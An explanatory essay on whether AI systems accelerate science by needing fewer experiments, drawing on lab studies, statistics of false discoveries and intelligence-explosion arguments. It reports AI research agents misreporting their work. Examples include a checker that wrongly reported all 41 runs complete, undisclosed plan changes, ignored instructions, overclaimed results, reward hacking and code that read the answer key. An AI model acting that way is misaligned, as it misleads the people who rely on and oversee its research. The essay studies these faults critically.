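Because oncologists removed the weaker ideas before testing, the share of tested drugs that worked depends on their judgment as well as on the system's proposals. To measure the system's contribution, researchers could mix its proposals with ones written by oncologists, hide the source, and test equal numbers of each. Comparing the number of laboratory tests per working drug for the two sources would then give an acceleration factor.

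In August 2026, Anthropic used AI models to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target, as many drugs do. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and another model, Mythos Preview, designed binders for 15 targets and succeeded on 14. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs, about 27 per cent, were confirmed as binders.

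According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Anthropic considers a success rate of 10 to 15 per cent typical for the field. At that rate, researchers test 6.7 to 10 designs for each binder they find, compared with 3.7 for Claude. This suggests an acceleration factor of roughly 2 to 3.

The comparison is approximate, because some targets are much easier than others and the typical rate comes from other projects. Claude also used existing protein-design software, so some of its success may be due to the software. A fairer comparison would be with protein engineers using the same software on the same 15 targets.

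The campaign tested an average of 88 designs per target and wasn't set up to use as few tests as possible. If every design independently had a 27 per cent chance of working, testing ten would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one binder. Testing more makes sense if the aim is to find an especially strong binder, and The Next Web reports that some of Claude's designs bound several times more tightly than the best published ones.

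### Why savings are harder in the laboratory

One of Ginkgo's plates usually takes 20 hours, long enough to run a five-second software test 14,400 times. Protein tests can be even slower. The Next Web says physical checks like those on Claude's binders still take weeks. Laboratories make up for this by testing many candidates at once.

Laboratory results are also noisy. Early in the protein project, GPT-5 noted that wells with the same recipe varied by more than 40 per cent. Staff found that they could dispense some ingredients more accurately in a weaker solution and that others were coming out of solution. After they changed the stock solutions, typical variation fell to 17 per cent. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, so reaching the same precision without these changes would have taken about 5.5 times as many wells (40 ÷ 17, squared).

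In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, noise did the most harm when good results occurred only within a narrow range of conditions. Adding noise barely changed the algorithm's eventual advantage over random choice but greatly increased the number of experiments needed to reach it.

Batch effects are differences between groups of experiments that are unrelated to what the researcher is testing. When Ginkgo was busy, for example, some plates stayed warm for up to 30 hours instead of 20, and others spent only six hours in a shaker. If a recipe does better in a new round, the cause could be the recipe, a fresh supply of lysate or a longer wait. Researchers can check by repeating a known recipe on every plate, but this uses wells that could have tested new recipes.

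Small experiments can be misleading too. Smith and colleagues tested their best recipes in plate wells and in larger tubes, where the mixture probably gets more oxygen. The recipe with the lowest cost in tubes made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in wells. Another recipe made 2.77 grams per litre in tubes and 0.78 in wells. A researcher who compared the two only in wells would have discarded the better one.

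A failed experiment may reveal little about why it failed. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026), a language-model agent tried to grow a crystalline film at different temperatures. It measured success with X-rays, and every film grown below 650 degrees Celsius got the same score, complete failure. An algorithm given only this score could not have ranked the failures by how close they were to success. The agent also examined microscope images, which showed that films grown at 250 to 320 degrees were almost featureless, while those grown at 400 to 630 degrees had bright particles covering 4 to 6 per cent of the surface.

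The agent used this difference to form ideas about what was going wrong, although the images couldn't show what the particles were made of. Getting more information from each experiment in this way is a more promising way to save experiments than choosing slightly better conditions. Berkeley's automated A-Lab is doing something similar. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the lab's researchers know what goes into the furnace and what comes out, but not which reactions happen in between. A new furnace will let them follow the reactions as they happen.

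An agent could also accidentally damage valuable equipment. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) gives this as one reason to test models carefully before researchers rely on them. A programmer can let an agent try something risky in a disposable copy of the software, but a laboratory usually has no spare furnace to use for such tests.

Much laboratory work also depends on skills that people learn by practice and find hard to describe. One example is stacking two sheets of graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, at the precise angle that lets them conduct electricity without resistance. Li's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *我国科学家实现二维量子材料异质结“AI造”* (2026), describes a robot that does this using image recognition. The robot records the movements, temperature and video of each attempt, and uses the data to improve its technique.

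The robot made about 100 stacked structures in 200 hours. In a separate series of 44 attempts at the special angle, 16 devices reached measurement at very low temperatures and nine of those were superconducting, or about one success for every five attempts. The report gives no comparable figure for people, so the robot's main demonstrated advantage is that it can repeat delicate work for hours and keep a complete record.

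Other robots are taking over similar work. Graphene-Info's *New embodied AI system realizes first AI-created graphene and graphene FET* describes Qumus, a group of language-model agents that controls robotic arms and a machine that peels thin layers off crystals with sticky tape. As robots learn to do these steps consistently, a failed experiment is less likely to result from clumsy handling, which makes it better evidence about the idea being tested.

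### What people still do

Smith and colleagues say that people in the laboratory mainly prepared ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines. But staff also made important changes before or during four of the six rounds. They fixed the stock solutions, bought new ingredients, improved the DNA and lysate, and changed the information and tools available to GPT-5. They also did the final tests in tubes by hand.

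Only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed had serious design faults. In one, it bypassed a fixed volume to make room for other ingredients, and the wells ended up with too much liquid. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well, so none made protein. Staff added a check to prevent the first mistake from recurring.

This error rate is low partly because Ginkgo's staff wrote all the procedures for the robots, and GPT-5 could only fill in recipes within them. Smith and colleagues chose this arrangement so that GPT-5 would spend laboratory time exploring recipes instead of writing and debugging procedures.

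## Telling a real finding from a false one

An agent that has tried thousands of recipes needs more experiments to find out whether the best one is really better, and those should be counted too. Suppose an AI finds a promising candidate after 10 experiments and a person finds one after 100, an acceleration factor of 10. If checking a candidate takes 11 more experiments, the totals are 21 and 111, and the factor falls to 5.3. If only one in five of the AI's candidates is real, while all of the person's are, the AI has to find and check five on average. That takes 105 experiments, almost as many as the person's 111.

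Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) built *CodeScientist*, a system that uses a language model to propose, write and run experiments on AI agents. It tried 50 ideas five times each, at an average of $4.23 and 131 minutes per attempt, and reported 19 discoveries. Outside reviewers read the reports, and researchers inspected the code and tried to replicate the results. Only six of the 19 held up as sound and at least slightly new. The system made about 13 attempts for each discovery it reported and about 42 for each one that held up, not counting the checking.

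### The best of 100 useless variants

An agent can make a false discovery even when every experiment is run correctly. Suppose it measures 100 variants of a program once each. None is better than the original, but each measurement contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each variant has a 99.3 per cent chance of scoring less than 2.46 above its true value, so the chance that all 100 do is 0.993 to the power of 100, or about one half. The best of the 100 will therefore look about 2.5 standard deviations better than the original, on average. With 16 variants the false lead is about 1.8, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2.

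Real searches usually contain some good variants. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain on average:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the variants' measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of that many random draws falls on average. In the example above, h² is 0, σ is 1 and κ is 2.5. If the variants' real gains also varied, with a standard deviation of 1, σ would be about 1.4 and h² would be 0.5. The winner would look 3.5 better than the average variant but would really be about 1.8 better.

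The remedy is to measure the winner again on a held-out test. The new measurements aren't biased upwards, so a useless winner's expected lead drops from 2.5 to zero. A single repeat is too noisy to tell a real improvement from a false one, but with 11 repeats the agent can accept the winner if its new average is at least 0.5 above the original's. A useless variant then has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and a variant that is truly better by 1 has a 5 per cent chance of failing. This assumes that the original's performance is already well known; if it isn't, the agent needs about 22 runs each of the original and the winner. Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many runs.

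Repeating only the winner takes far fewer runs than measuring every variant more carefully. Four measurements of each variant would take 400 runs and still leave a false lead of 1.25. But repeating only the winner misses any good variant that didn't come first. If one of the 100 is truly better by 1, it has only about an 8 per cent chance of coming first, and about a 38 per cent chance of being in the top ten. This is a reason to retest several leaders. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that does so. It first measures how much the score varies between random seeds, then reruns its top few candidates on new seeds, and counts an improvement only if it is at least twice that variation.

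Hu and Tang measured how much luck inflated reported progress in small language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. When the models used the same 16 test questions throughout, their final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than their accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 per cent of the proposed changes were real improvements, depending on the setting. Testing the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points. Stricter rules for accepting changes didn't produce better final instructions, so in these tests luck distorted the reported progress more than it harmed the final instructions.

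Retesting can also reverse a ranking. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES with random search for designing reward signals to train other programs. On three random seeds per task, the best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 and the best from random search scored 0.610. On ten new seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower and all three random-search finalists scored higher, so the best scores were 0.596 for CMA-ES and 0.632 for random search. Selecting candidates that had scored well by luck explains the falls but not the rises, which may come from the choice of new seeds.

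A program can pass a retest because its code happens to be good, even if the idea behind it has little value. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Implementation Lottery* by having new programs written for ideas that had already produced a winner. On average, the winners were about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the new programs, though a few of the 31 tasks accounted for much of that gap. Anyone who claims that an idea works, and not just one program, should therefore plan for new implementations too.

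### Faults in the order of the research cycle

Agents also reach false results through faulty research. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts to have AI agents take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper. Six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and judged the work, and Claude wrote and ran the code. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper for Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. Four attempts are too few to show how common a fault is, but later studies have measured several of the same faults.

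#### Settling early on one explanation

One attempt used Hanabi, a cooperative card game, to study how AI players adapt to unfamiliar partners. When the program failed, the model often wrongly identified the software library that supplied the game as the cause. It then violated its instructions by replacing the correct library with an outdated one, presumably recalled from training.

The sign of this fault is that an agent explains unrelated failures with a single cause. An agent can guard against it by naming at least two possible causes and running a test that distinguishes them before it changes anything. Sometimes it may be better to start again with a new agent. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a record of dead-end work and found signs that the record kept them on the wrong path more than the extra text alone would have.

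Models tend to leave out the explanation that there is no effect. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports on 6,749 scientists who rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model proposed a null hypothesis without prompting, while people did so more freely.

#### Running a test that cannot fail

Another of Trehan and Chopra's attempts tested a new planning method on FrozenLake, a simple game in which the player crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole. The player almost never fell in with either the new method or the old one, so the experiment gave no information about which was better, however many times the agents ran it.

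Comparing against a broken baseline is just as uninformative. In a third attempt, the agents rebuilt an existing program called Dreamer for comparison, but accidentally set its rewards to zero, so part of it had nothing to learn from. It performed 95 per cent below its published level. Researchers can avoid this problem by reproducing the baseline's known score before comparing anything with it.

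Psychologists have studied a subtler version of the fault since 1960, when Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and let them test other triples. Someone who suspected that each number was two more than the last might try 8, 10, 12 and be told that it followed the rule. But the real rule was "any increasing numbers", which 8, 10, 12 also fits. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have refuted the guess, because those numbers follow the real rule but don't go up by two.

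Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave similar puzzles to 11 language models. The models mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. When the prompt encouraged them to look for counterexamples, the average share of puzzles they solved rose from 42 to 56 per cent. One such prompt also reduced the turns Gemini 2.5 Pro needed on the puzzles it solved, from an average of 11.1 to 8.5. This directly saves experiments, though the two averages don't cover exactly the same puzzles.

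Testing a case that fits the hypothesis can still refute it if the true rule is narrower than the hypothesis. An agent can detect a test that can't fail by trying to write down beforehand which result would count against its hypothesis. If it can't name one, it should choose another test.

#### Misreading or ignoring a contrary result

The largest measurement of how agents treat evidence comes from Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran three models more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight fields, such as identifying unknown metals in a simulated solution, and analysed a sample of the transcripts:

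| Pattern | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent never changed a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief because a result refuted it | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

Leaving a result unused is not always a failure of reasoning, because an agent that follows a fixed procedure may have no belief to revise. Unused results were most common in such tasks (82 per cent), but the figure was still 60 per cent when the agent had to form and test hypotheses. Nobody scored human scientists on the same tasks, so the table can't show that people do better.

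The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained differences in success, and the choice of harness for only 1.5 per cent. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that developers will have to change how they train the models, but they compared only two simple harnesses. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tested a protocol that makes an agent state how strongly it believes each hypothesis and link every change of belief to a piece of evidence. Agents using it completed the whole cycle and sometimes reversed their beliefs, whereas an agent that only planned its work never explicitly updated any. The record also makes it easy to see when an agent has ignored a refutation, because the refuted hypothesis keeps its old probability.

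Trehan and Chopra's one successful attempt depended on accepting a result that contradicted the agents' hypothesis. The agents expected a chatbot's answers to become inconsistent when someone tried to trick it into breaking its rules, but a detector based on this idea missed 85 to 98 per cent of the attacks. The revision agent then changed the project into a study of why the detector failed. The main reason was that well-trained chatbots refuse in nearly the same words every time.

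#### Changing the plan without saying so

In the FrozenLake project, the new method was supposed to search a tree of possible future moves. After an hour, the program had completed less than 1 per cent of its training. Claude treated this slowness as an error and replaced the tree search with a simpler standard method. A separate evaluation agent noticed that the project's name no longer described what the code did.

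*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a less visible case. Claude Fable 5 had planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The model then wrote a checker that took its list of runs from that program instead of the original plan. The checker reported all 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

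Researchers often have good reasons to change a plan, but a reader may then credit the result to a method that nobody tested. Saving a dated plan before the first run and having a separate agent compare it with the code and logs would have exposed both changes.

#### Declaring success on weak evidence

Trehan and Chopra's writing agent called work "the first ever paper" in its field and played down failed runs. In the project on chatbots, a person had to point out that some outputs were degenerate. The agents had judged the results from summaries written during the experiments rather than the raw logs, so an optimistic summary carried over into the paper. Software fixes that hide a symptom and reward hacking by the weak-to-strong researchers can mislead in the same way.

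Lee and colleagues read the transcripts of 64 research runs and found that agents accepted their own work too easily in 58. In 34 runs, an agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. The best remedy is a check that the agent did not design, using raw data that it did not select.

### What outsiders can check

An outsider can apply that remedy only if the developers release the records it requires. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems, most of them built on language models, and found what they call a verification gap. Developers had released code for 83 per cent of the systems, but only 38 per cent had publicly available random seeds or execution records, which are needed to reproduce a run. Only 38 per cent had a documented method of checking that a result was new.

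Nine of the systems ran the whole research cycle by themselves. Seven checked their results only through mechanical reruns. An eighth had a stronger check, according to its developers, but no one outside the project had confirmed it. The ninth, whose experiments tested its claims externally, predates language-model agents. The sample is small, and most of the systems work on machine learning, where checking should be easiest.

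Reviewers judge papers more accurately when they also have the logs and code. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) had a language model look for papers whose AI authors had tried several methods and reported only the one with the best test result. The model was right 53.5 per cent of the time with the paper alone, barely better than a coin toss, and 70 per cent of the time with the logs and code. AI reviewers that see only the text do even worse against deliberate deception. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test in which they accepted up to 82 per cent of fabricated papers.

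### A society of 936 agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), released in November, tested AI agents as both researchers and reviewers on a much larger scale. Thirty-five human-run laboratories operated 936 agents for twelve weeks. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents, about two thirds of them based on Claude, produced 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages. Most of the experiments trained or examined small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

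Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 publicly corrected their own claims before their studies came out, making 32 corrections in all, often within hours. The agents also reported many failures. Only 22.6 per cent of the studies supported their main hypothesis, and negative results received as many citations as positive ones once both earned the same credit. Agents reproduced every headline finding they recalculated from the saved output files.

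#### Reviewers that ran the code

One laboratory founded a journal whose AI referees wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If half of all drafts are flawed, their objection raises the probability of a flaw only from 50 to 52 per cent. The journal's editor, an AI agent, concluded that these referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

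Reading the code worked better. While refereeing was interrupted, the editor read the code of three waiting papers and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

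A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into short programs and ran them on the authors' data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120. The criticisms were therefore useful, but the editor could tell which were right only by running them.

An agent can recalculate a number without understanding it. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 per cent presented this as proof that no effect existed, although a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real one. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by usage limits and described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

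#### Rigour and novelty

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's but introduced far fewer new concepts. The evidence for greater rigour is weak. Two Gemini models compared 202 agent studies with similar human preprints and scored the agents about 2 points higher out of 10 for rigour. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. The judges also read only text, and in another part of the study all 21 configurations of text-only judges failed a basic check using scrambled text.

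The same judges gave human papers only 0.39 points more for novelty. A comparison of papers on continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without losing old ones, found a much larger gap:

| | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a solution that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

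Major conferences, which favour new methods and positive results, had accepted all the human papers, while the agent studies had passed no such selection, so the true gap is probably smaller than the measured one. But the agents did tend to diagnose problems in test systems they had built themselves, without offering a solution. In separate trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader's approach, much as the weak-to-strong researchers had.

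### Which faults have shrunk

Newer models report their work much more honestly. Lee and colleagues gave nine combinations of model and harness 15 open research problems each, with detailed requirements from scientists, most of whom had worked at US national laboratories. They then had GPT-6 Astra check each paper against the agent's code and logs. These are the results for two pairs of older and newer models:

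| Papers out of 15 with each fault | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers contradict the records | 14 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Paper doesn't match the code | 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Claims work that the agent never did | 11 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Fails at least one honesty requirement | 15 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Misses the scientist's research targets | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

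Undisclosed changes of plan and false claims of success have therefore become much rarer. GPT-6 Astra's lead may be somewhat exaggerated because it graded its own papers, but self-grading can't explain the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

The last row shows no such progress. None of the 135 papers met all the requirements, and only one, by GPT-6 Astra, was both honest and complete. More time didn't seem to help either, since an agent's longer runs were no better than its shorter ones. In one project, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that its method had missed its target for sample efficiency and had done worse than the baseline on all three new materials. It then wrote the paper instead of working further on the method.

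It is less clear whether newer models are better at choosing tests that could prove them wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more of the number puzzles than any other model, and a relatively large share of its tests went against its own guess. But with extended reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models solved more puzzles while making fewer such tests. When Ríos-García and colleagues measured how models revise their beliefs, the newest model they tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated their measurements on the models of late 2026.

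## From fewer experiments to faster research

An AI that needs half as many experiments as a person won't necessarily finish a project in half the time. Researchers also read, plan, build equipment, write code and analyse results, and this work may take longer than the experiments.

### The speed-up formula

Suppose that experiments take up a share f of a project's time and other work takes up the remaining 1 − f. An AI divides the number of experiments by k and does the other work s times as fast. The project then takes (1 − f)/s + f/k of its original time, so

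total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f)/s + f/k)

Here k is the acceleration factor if the experiments run one after another and all take the same amount of time. Computer engineers use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it.

Take a ten-month project with six months of experiments, so that f is 0.6. If an AI does the other work ten times as fast and halves the number of experiments, the project takes 0.4 + 3, or 3.4 months. The speed-up is about 2.9. Other values of k give these results:

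| Experiments divided by (k) | Speed-up if other work keeps its old pace (s = 1) | Speed-up if other work is ten times as fast (s = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 10 |
| No experiments at all | 2.5 | 25 |

Raising k alone soon brings little further benefit, because even an AI that needed no experiments would still have four months of other work to do. Speeding up only the other work helps even less, because the six months of experiments remain and the project can be at most 1.67 times as fast. But once the other work is ten times as fast, experiments take up 94 per cent of the remaining time, and halving the experiments then makes the project almost twice as fast.

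Running fewer experiments saves more time if each one needs its own planning and analysis, because skipping an experiment also skips that work. If all the other work were planning and analysis for particular experiments, halving the experiments would halve the length of the project. But choosing better experiments can take more thought. If a person halves six months of experiments by doubling four months of other work, the project takes 3 + 8 = 11 months instead of 10. An AI that thinks quickly can deliberate much more in the same time.

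Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve provides an example of the formula. It made one piece of code used in training the Gemini models 23 per cent faster, but training time fell by only 1 per cent, so that code must have accounted for only about 5 per cent of the training time.

Running the same experiments in parallel would also shorten the project, so a shorter project is evidence of sample efficiency only if someone counted the experiments.

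### Where intelligence stops helping

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discussed the limits on a very capable AI in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei suggests asking how much a task gains from a little more intelligence and what else limits it. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may also be missing. For example, particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Chaotic systems, human institutions and the laws of physics impose further limits.

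Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits in time, for example by using cells in a dish for experiments that once required live animals. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, a speed-up of about tenfold. If experiments take 60 per cent of the time, even instantaneous thinking would not achieve that speed-up alone. Biologists would also have to cut the time they spend on experiments to a sixth, by running fewer of them, running them faster or running more at once.

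### Must AI research wait for computing power?

People who do AI research don't have to wait for cells to grow, but their experiments need computing power. Some of them argue that an AI company with a million automated researchers would soon be waiting for its chips to finish running experiments. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which changes will improve a model, and the easy improvements run out first, so each new one takes more experiments.

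*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a strict form of this claim. In its model,

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is how much further better algorithms make a given amount of training compute go, E is spending on compute for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. The equation has no term for researchers, human or artificial. Because β is positive, each further percentage gain in A is harder than the last, and a company can keep A growing at a steady rate only by continually raising E. An AI that halved the compute needed for each improvement would have the same effect as a one-off doubling of E. Progress would speed up for a while and then fall back to the pace that the growth of compute allows.

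Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, sets out a more flexible version and then argues against it. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware. The sceptical argument borrows an economic formula for how two resources combine:

Y = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

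Y is the pace of software progress, L is the amount of thinking and K is the amount of compute, with all three equal to 1 today. The number ρ measures how easily one resource can replace the other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, the term with L shrinks towards zero as L grows, and Y can't rise above 2^(−1/ρ):

| ρ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
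| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no limit |

When ρ is −1, this is the same as the speed-up formula above for a project that spends half its time on experiments. That formula assumes that thinking can't replace an experiment, while a ρ closer to zero means that it partly can.

Economists' estimates for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. The research organisation Epoch AI pointed to an estimate for American factories of about −0.4, which would limit AI software progress to six times its present pace. Davidson gives several reasons to expect a value closer to zero in AI research. The factory estimates come from small changes in the ratio of workers to machines, usually a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. They also tend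 to cover periods too short for companies to reorganise around the resource they have most of.

Davidson also argues that the number of experiments limits progress, rather than the number of chips. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to reach a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models with that ability. The largest models have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so researchers can run fewer experiments at close to that size than they could ten years ago, yet progress hasn't slowed. This counts against the objection that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter.

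A commenter on Davidson's post extended the argument by pointing out that the formula treats thinking and compute alike, so it also limits what extra compute can do. If a company had today's researchers but only a person with an abacus for compute, the formula with ρ at −0.4 would predict that modern chips could speed up its progress only about sixfold, which is absurd. This is a strong objection to applying the formula over such a wide range, but it doesn't show how much today's companies would gain from more thinking alone.

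Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so compute would not hold back the early stages of an explosion but might stop it later. Davidson's quick best guess is that there is a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could achieve the equivalent of at least 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

### Judgement in place of experiments

Most of Davidson's replies describe ways to run more experiments on the same chips. One is to stop bad runs early. Suppose a researcher has 100 training runs of ten hours each and can recognise 80 of them as failures after one hour. Stopping those 80 cuts the total from 1,000 hours to 280, but the researcher has still started 100 experiments. To run fewer experiments, the researcher has to reject bad ideas before testing them or design more informative tests.

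Some evidence suggests that AI systems can get by with fewer experiments, to a limited extent. The Meta model that ranks an agent's proposed experiments before they are run reduced the computing time needed by a factor of about 1.6. If the number of experiments in the ten-month project fell by the same factor, with the other work ten times as fast, the total speed-up would rise from 1.6 to 2.4. Davidson also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a company would progress six times faster if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. That suggests that judgement matters a great deal, although the figure is a guess about people rather than a measurement of AI.

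It is less clear how an AI would acquire better judgement than the best researchers. People develop it by seeing how many experiments turn out. An AI could do the same by running huge numbers of experiments, but that would use up the compute it was supposed to save. It could instead learn more than people do from each result, but this is doubtful with current methods because models need far more training data than people do. It could also start from ordinary judgement and reason for a very long time, though the gains from doing so may soon shrink. Learning from the records of a company's past experiments would take less compute, because the company has already run them.

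Small experiments can also mislead an AI about large ones. One of the weak-to-strong researcher's best methods for small models produced no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. An AI also still needs the minimum number of tests, however good its judgement.

### Vulnerabilities and speed records

If AI were making all kinds of discovery much faster, public records should show it. By August 2026, they showed much faster discovery in some fields but not in others.

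The clearest rise was in software vulnerabilities, faults an attacker could exploit. The table compares all of 2025 with only part of 2026. Curl transfers data over the internet, and OpenSSL encrypts it.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026 so far | Of these, credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | at least 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
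| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

Reports don't always mention AI, so its true share may be larger. Some of the rise may also come from people spending more on the search. In April, Anthropic promised to donate up to $100 million of model use for finding and fixing such faults. In the first half of 2026, the number of reported vulnerabilities was 45 per cent higher than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10 per cent. Attacks can lag behind discoveries, but the new faults may also be less useful to attackers on average.

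These figures measure the speed of discovery, not the number of experiments. The databases record the faults that people and agents found but omit the program runs used to find them. A thousand agents trying random inputs all night could produce the same rise as one agent that chose its inputs well.

Public optimisation records come closer to the question, because competitors usually have to run many experiments to improve on them. Most showed no clear acceleration by August:

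- In the nanoGPT speedrun, competitors train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019. AI systems have received credit for five improvements, which make up a fairly small share of the total.
- In a similar contest for recognising small pictures, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent. People had made improvements of that size before.
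- The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale since 2013. Only one change credits a language model, and it made the program 0.6 per cent faster.
- Gurobi, a program that solves planning and scheduling problems, became 13 per cent faster in its 2024 release and 0.6 per cent faster in its 2025 release.

Prime Intellect's agents used about 10,000 runs to get their 2 per cent improvement on the nanoGPT task, so at least one of these gains came from many experiments rather than well-chosen ones. Well-optimised programs may have few improvements left, so the slow progress elsewhere doesn't prove that AI chooses experiments badly. AI companies may also be keeping their best discoveries secret, and Anthropic limits how much its public models help with developing advanced language models.

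### Proofs without new observations

AI has sped up mathematics too, although it is hard to say by how much. The number of combinatorics papers submitted to the main online archive rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more important results. Old lists of open problems are a better guide. By August, AI had helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, from Stephen Smale's 1998 list, and one and a half problems from Ben Green's list of 100. Mathematicians had previously settled just under two of Green's problems a year.

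Much bigger results followed in the autumn. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Jarred Sumner, who supervised the port of Bun and is not a mathematician, had prompted Claude to attempt the problem. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the community that maintains Lean certified it the next day. The hypothesis had been on David Hilbert's 1900 list of problems, Smale's list and the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of million-dollar problems.

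OpenAI's models settled how quickly the work of multiplying two square matrices (grids of numbers) grows with their size. For very large n-by-n matrices, the number of operations is roughly n raised to some power. Researchers had lowered the best known exponent from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990 and 2.3713 in 2024. As of August, this record was another example of optimisation without acceleration. OpenAI published a faster method in October, and on 24 November it released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. No later method can lower the exponent further, and the drop from 2.3713 was about 50 times the total progress between 2010 and 2024.

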